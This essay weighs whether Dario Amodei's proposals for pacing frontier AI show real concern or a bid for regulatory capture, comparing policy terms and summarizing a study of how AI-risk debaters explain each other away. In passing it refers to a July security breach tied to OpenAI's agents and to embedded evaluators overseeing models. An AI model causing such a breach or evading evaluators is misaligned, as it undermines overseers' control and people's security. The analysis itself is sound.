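The terms of a proposal are better evidence of motive than its tone. If Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from competition, we would expect the terms to restrict mainly its rivals and to shield Anthropic from stricter rules. If he is worried about AI, we would expect him to support terms that bind Anthropic at least as tightly as anyone else. Parekh describes most of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passages on state law and liability.

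| Issue | What would suit Anthropic | What Amodei proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | All of them, including small rivals | Only those at or near the frontier |
| State laws | A federal law that overrides stricter state laws | A federal minimum, which states can exceed in most areas |
| Lawsuits | Protection for companies that obey the rules | No such protection |
| Power to block training | None over its own models | Power over every frontier company |
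| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Short or none | 60 to 90 days by law |
| Chinese competitors | Tighter export controls | Tighter export controls |
| A general pause | None | None |

The first four rows count against Sacks's explanation. He complained that the rules would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" in ordinary businesses, but a firm adapting a small model would be far from the frontier. His case is stronger for ambitious startups, which would face the full cost of the rules just as they began to threaten the leaders. Lawmakers could also lower the threshold later to cover smaller models, because safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter.

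The wait is harder to classify, because its effect depends on the wording. If every company must wait after each big improvement on its own last model, they all lose the same time, and the leader keeps its lead. If only a model that advances the whole field triggers the wait, the leader loses time while others catch up. Anthropic's voluntary rule is of the second kind. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants in law. A worried company might choose a short wait to limit the time it loses while its competitors keep working, and a cynical one might choose it to look responsible with little delay.

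The last two rows suit Anthropic, but they also fit Amodei's stated views. He opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He has also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" (Willison, 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Stopping it would protect Anthropic's business and slow its Chinese rivals.

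A company also risks little by proposing a strict law if nobody expects it to pass. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. That may soon change, since Parekh reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. If a bill then might pass, we will learn more from Anthropic's lobbying than we did from the essay. A company that wanted regulatory capture would start asking for an override of state laws or for protection from lawsuits.

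Anthropic has already given something up. Parekh reports that it has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security with more than 100 to follow, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than Amodei seems to be, says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't.

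### The more convenient half of the belief

Amodei believes that AI is very dangerous and that careful companies can make the danger very small. Critics looking for rationalization at Anthropic may do better to examine the second belief than the first, because it is more useful to a company that builds AI. Without it, Anthropic would have no good reason to exist, and Amodei says "we would stop" if he ever stopped believing AI could be built safely.

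Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a race to the top, in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and rivals copy them. He admits that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. So the strategy gives Anthropic a reason to seek the lead, which an ambitious company would want to do anyway. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job, and says Amodei "has to take this position" to justify the strategy.

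A convenient belief isn't necessarily false, and the strategy may have worked. Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators on its own in September, and by the end of the month the companies had signed a White House accord that, according to Amodei, encourages similar steps across the industry. But outsiders have more reason to discount Amodei's confidence that the danger is manageable than his statement that it exists, which is roughly the reverse of what Sacks suspects.

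### What skeptics stand to gain

The most obvious motive for skepticism is profit. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, and a slowdown or tighter export controls could reduce its sales. He disagreed with Amodei's first essay when the heads of several AI companies supported it. Disagreeing served Nvidia's interests, so the fact that he did so is weak evidence about the danger. We would learn much more if Huang called for a slowdown, or if a safety charity announced that its cause was less urgent than it had thought.

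Protecting professional standing is a less obvious motive. In an essay that also appears on the philosopher Joshua May's blog, Kumar, Themelis and other members of a Boston University lab argue that academics, writers and artists accept weak arguments against AI because AI threatens their income and status. They compare this with the hype of AI executives, who they think have probably convinced themselves too.

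They also examine the critics' arguments one at a time and find, for example, that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, against 14 tonnes from everything the average American does. The low figure shows that chatbot use does little environmental harm, while the motive only helps to explain why so many people accepted the contrary claim without checking. It is right to examine the argument before the motive, because if you start with the motive, you are likely to find the argument weak whether it is or not.

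Their targets are critics of AI in general, and they count human extinction among the worries that deserve to be taken seriously. Still, the same motive could make someone skeptical of catastrophe. A scholar who would hate to be replaced by a language model may be glad to hear that such models only parrot their training data, and a machine that can't do a scholar's job is unlikely to take over the world. But someone who resents AI might just as easily believe that it will kill everyone. One guest on Lex Fridman's podcast argued that fear of AI comes from prominent men in science who can't bear to lose their place as the smartest people around. If a threat to someone's status can explain both disbelief in catastrophe and fear of it, finding that motive is almost no evidence about which of the two is justified.

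Disbelief can also be comforting. Most people would rather not think that they and their children may die early, and a danger that nobody has experienced is easy to ignore. Altman had been a leading advocate of fast development, but Axios reports that he called the July incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he then said companies might have to pace AI. Perhaps the incident ended a comfortable habit of not thinking about the danger, or perhaps he changed his mind because he learned something new about what OpenAI's agents would do. Belief can be comforting too, as Cegłowski said when he compared it to religion. It can give people a mission and a circle of friends.

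### How often each side explains the other away

Accusations of bad motives are prominent in the political dispute, but they seem rare in longer discussions. *Why They Disagree* (Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, December 2025, revised September 2026) covers nearly every episode of Fridman's podcast up to March 2026. Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and premises, and a third combined their results. The premises could be facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgments, and the models also added premises that speakers left unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

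The models then grouped the chains on each side by the causal story they told. These are the groups in the debate about existential risk that explain why the other side believes what it does, rather than answering its arguments:

| Explanation | Side giving it | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| People deny the danger or grow complacent, partly because it is unsettling | Pessimists | 6 |
| Fiction has taught people to expect a robot takeover | Optimists | 2 |
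| Prominent men fear losing their status | Optimists | 1 |
| Belief in doom resembles a religion | Optimists | 1 |

The full catalog has 115 pessimistic chains and 101 optimistic ones. About 5% of the pessimistic chains and 4% of the optimistic ones explain the other side away, a difference too small to mean anything. The six pessimistic chains that do this may not all be about motives, because the group combines complacency, self-censorship and denial. The other chains in the catalog are mostly about questions such as how fast AI will improve and whether people can control it.

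Guests from industry were less often pessimistic about AI's risks than other guests. Financial interest could explain that, but so could career choice, as in the surveys of AI researchers. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, with an average of 5.85 against 5.47. This is weak support for the suspicion that worried people are too fond of long arguments, because the gap is less than half a premise and the result covers every kind of AI risk, including unemployment. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to explain themselves more fully.

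The low counts show that both sides offer arguments outsiders can examine, but not that those arguments convinced the people offering them. A guest who wanted to protect an investment would hardly mention it on a podcast, and would talk about forecasts and mechanisms like everyone else.

### Testimony and argument

Motives matter most when we have to take someone's word. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's unreleased models, so if Amodei says the models frighten him, they have to ask what he gains by saying it. They should ask the same about Huang's reassurance. In both cases, a strong motive makes the statement weaker evidence by bringing its likelihood ratio closer to 1. The ratio falls below 1 only if the speaker is more likely to make the statement when it is false than when it is true.

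An argument that others can check doesn't depend on its author in this way. Marc Andreessen, one of Fridman's guests and a venture capitalist with money in AI companies, said that arguments for extinction risk from AI lack testable hypotheses. His investments are a reason to discount his confidence, but anyone can check his claim by looking for testable hypotheses in those arguments.

Amodei may be sincere and still be wrong about the danger, the remedy, or who should apply it. Karpf agrees with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

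Embedded evaluators would be useful whatever Amodei's motives are, because people outside the company would check some of its claims. The evaluators have motives too. An organization that tests AI for danger has some interest in AI seeming dangerous, and one that depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it. If evaluators published their methods and evidence, outsiders could judge the findings without guessing which motive was stronger.
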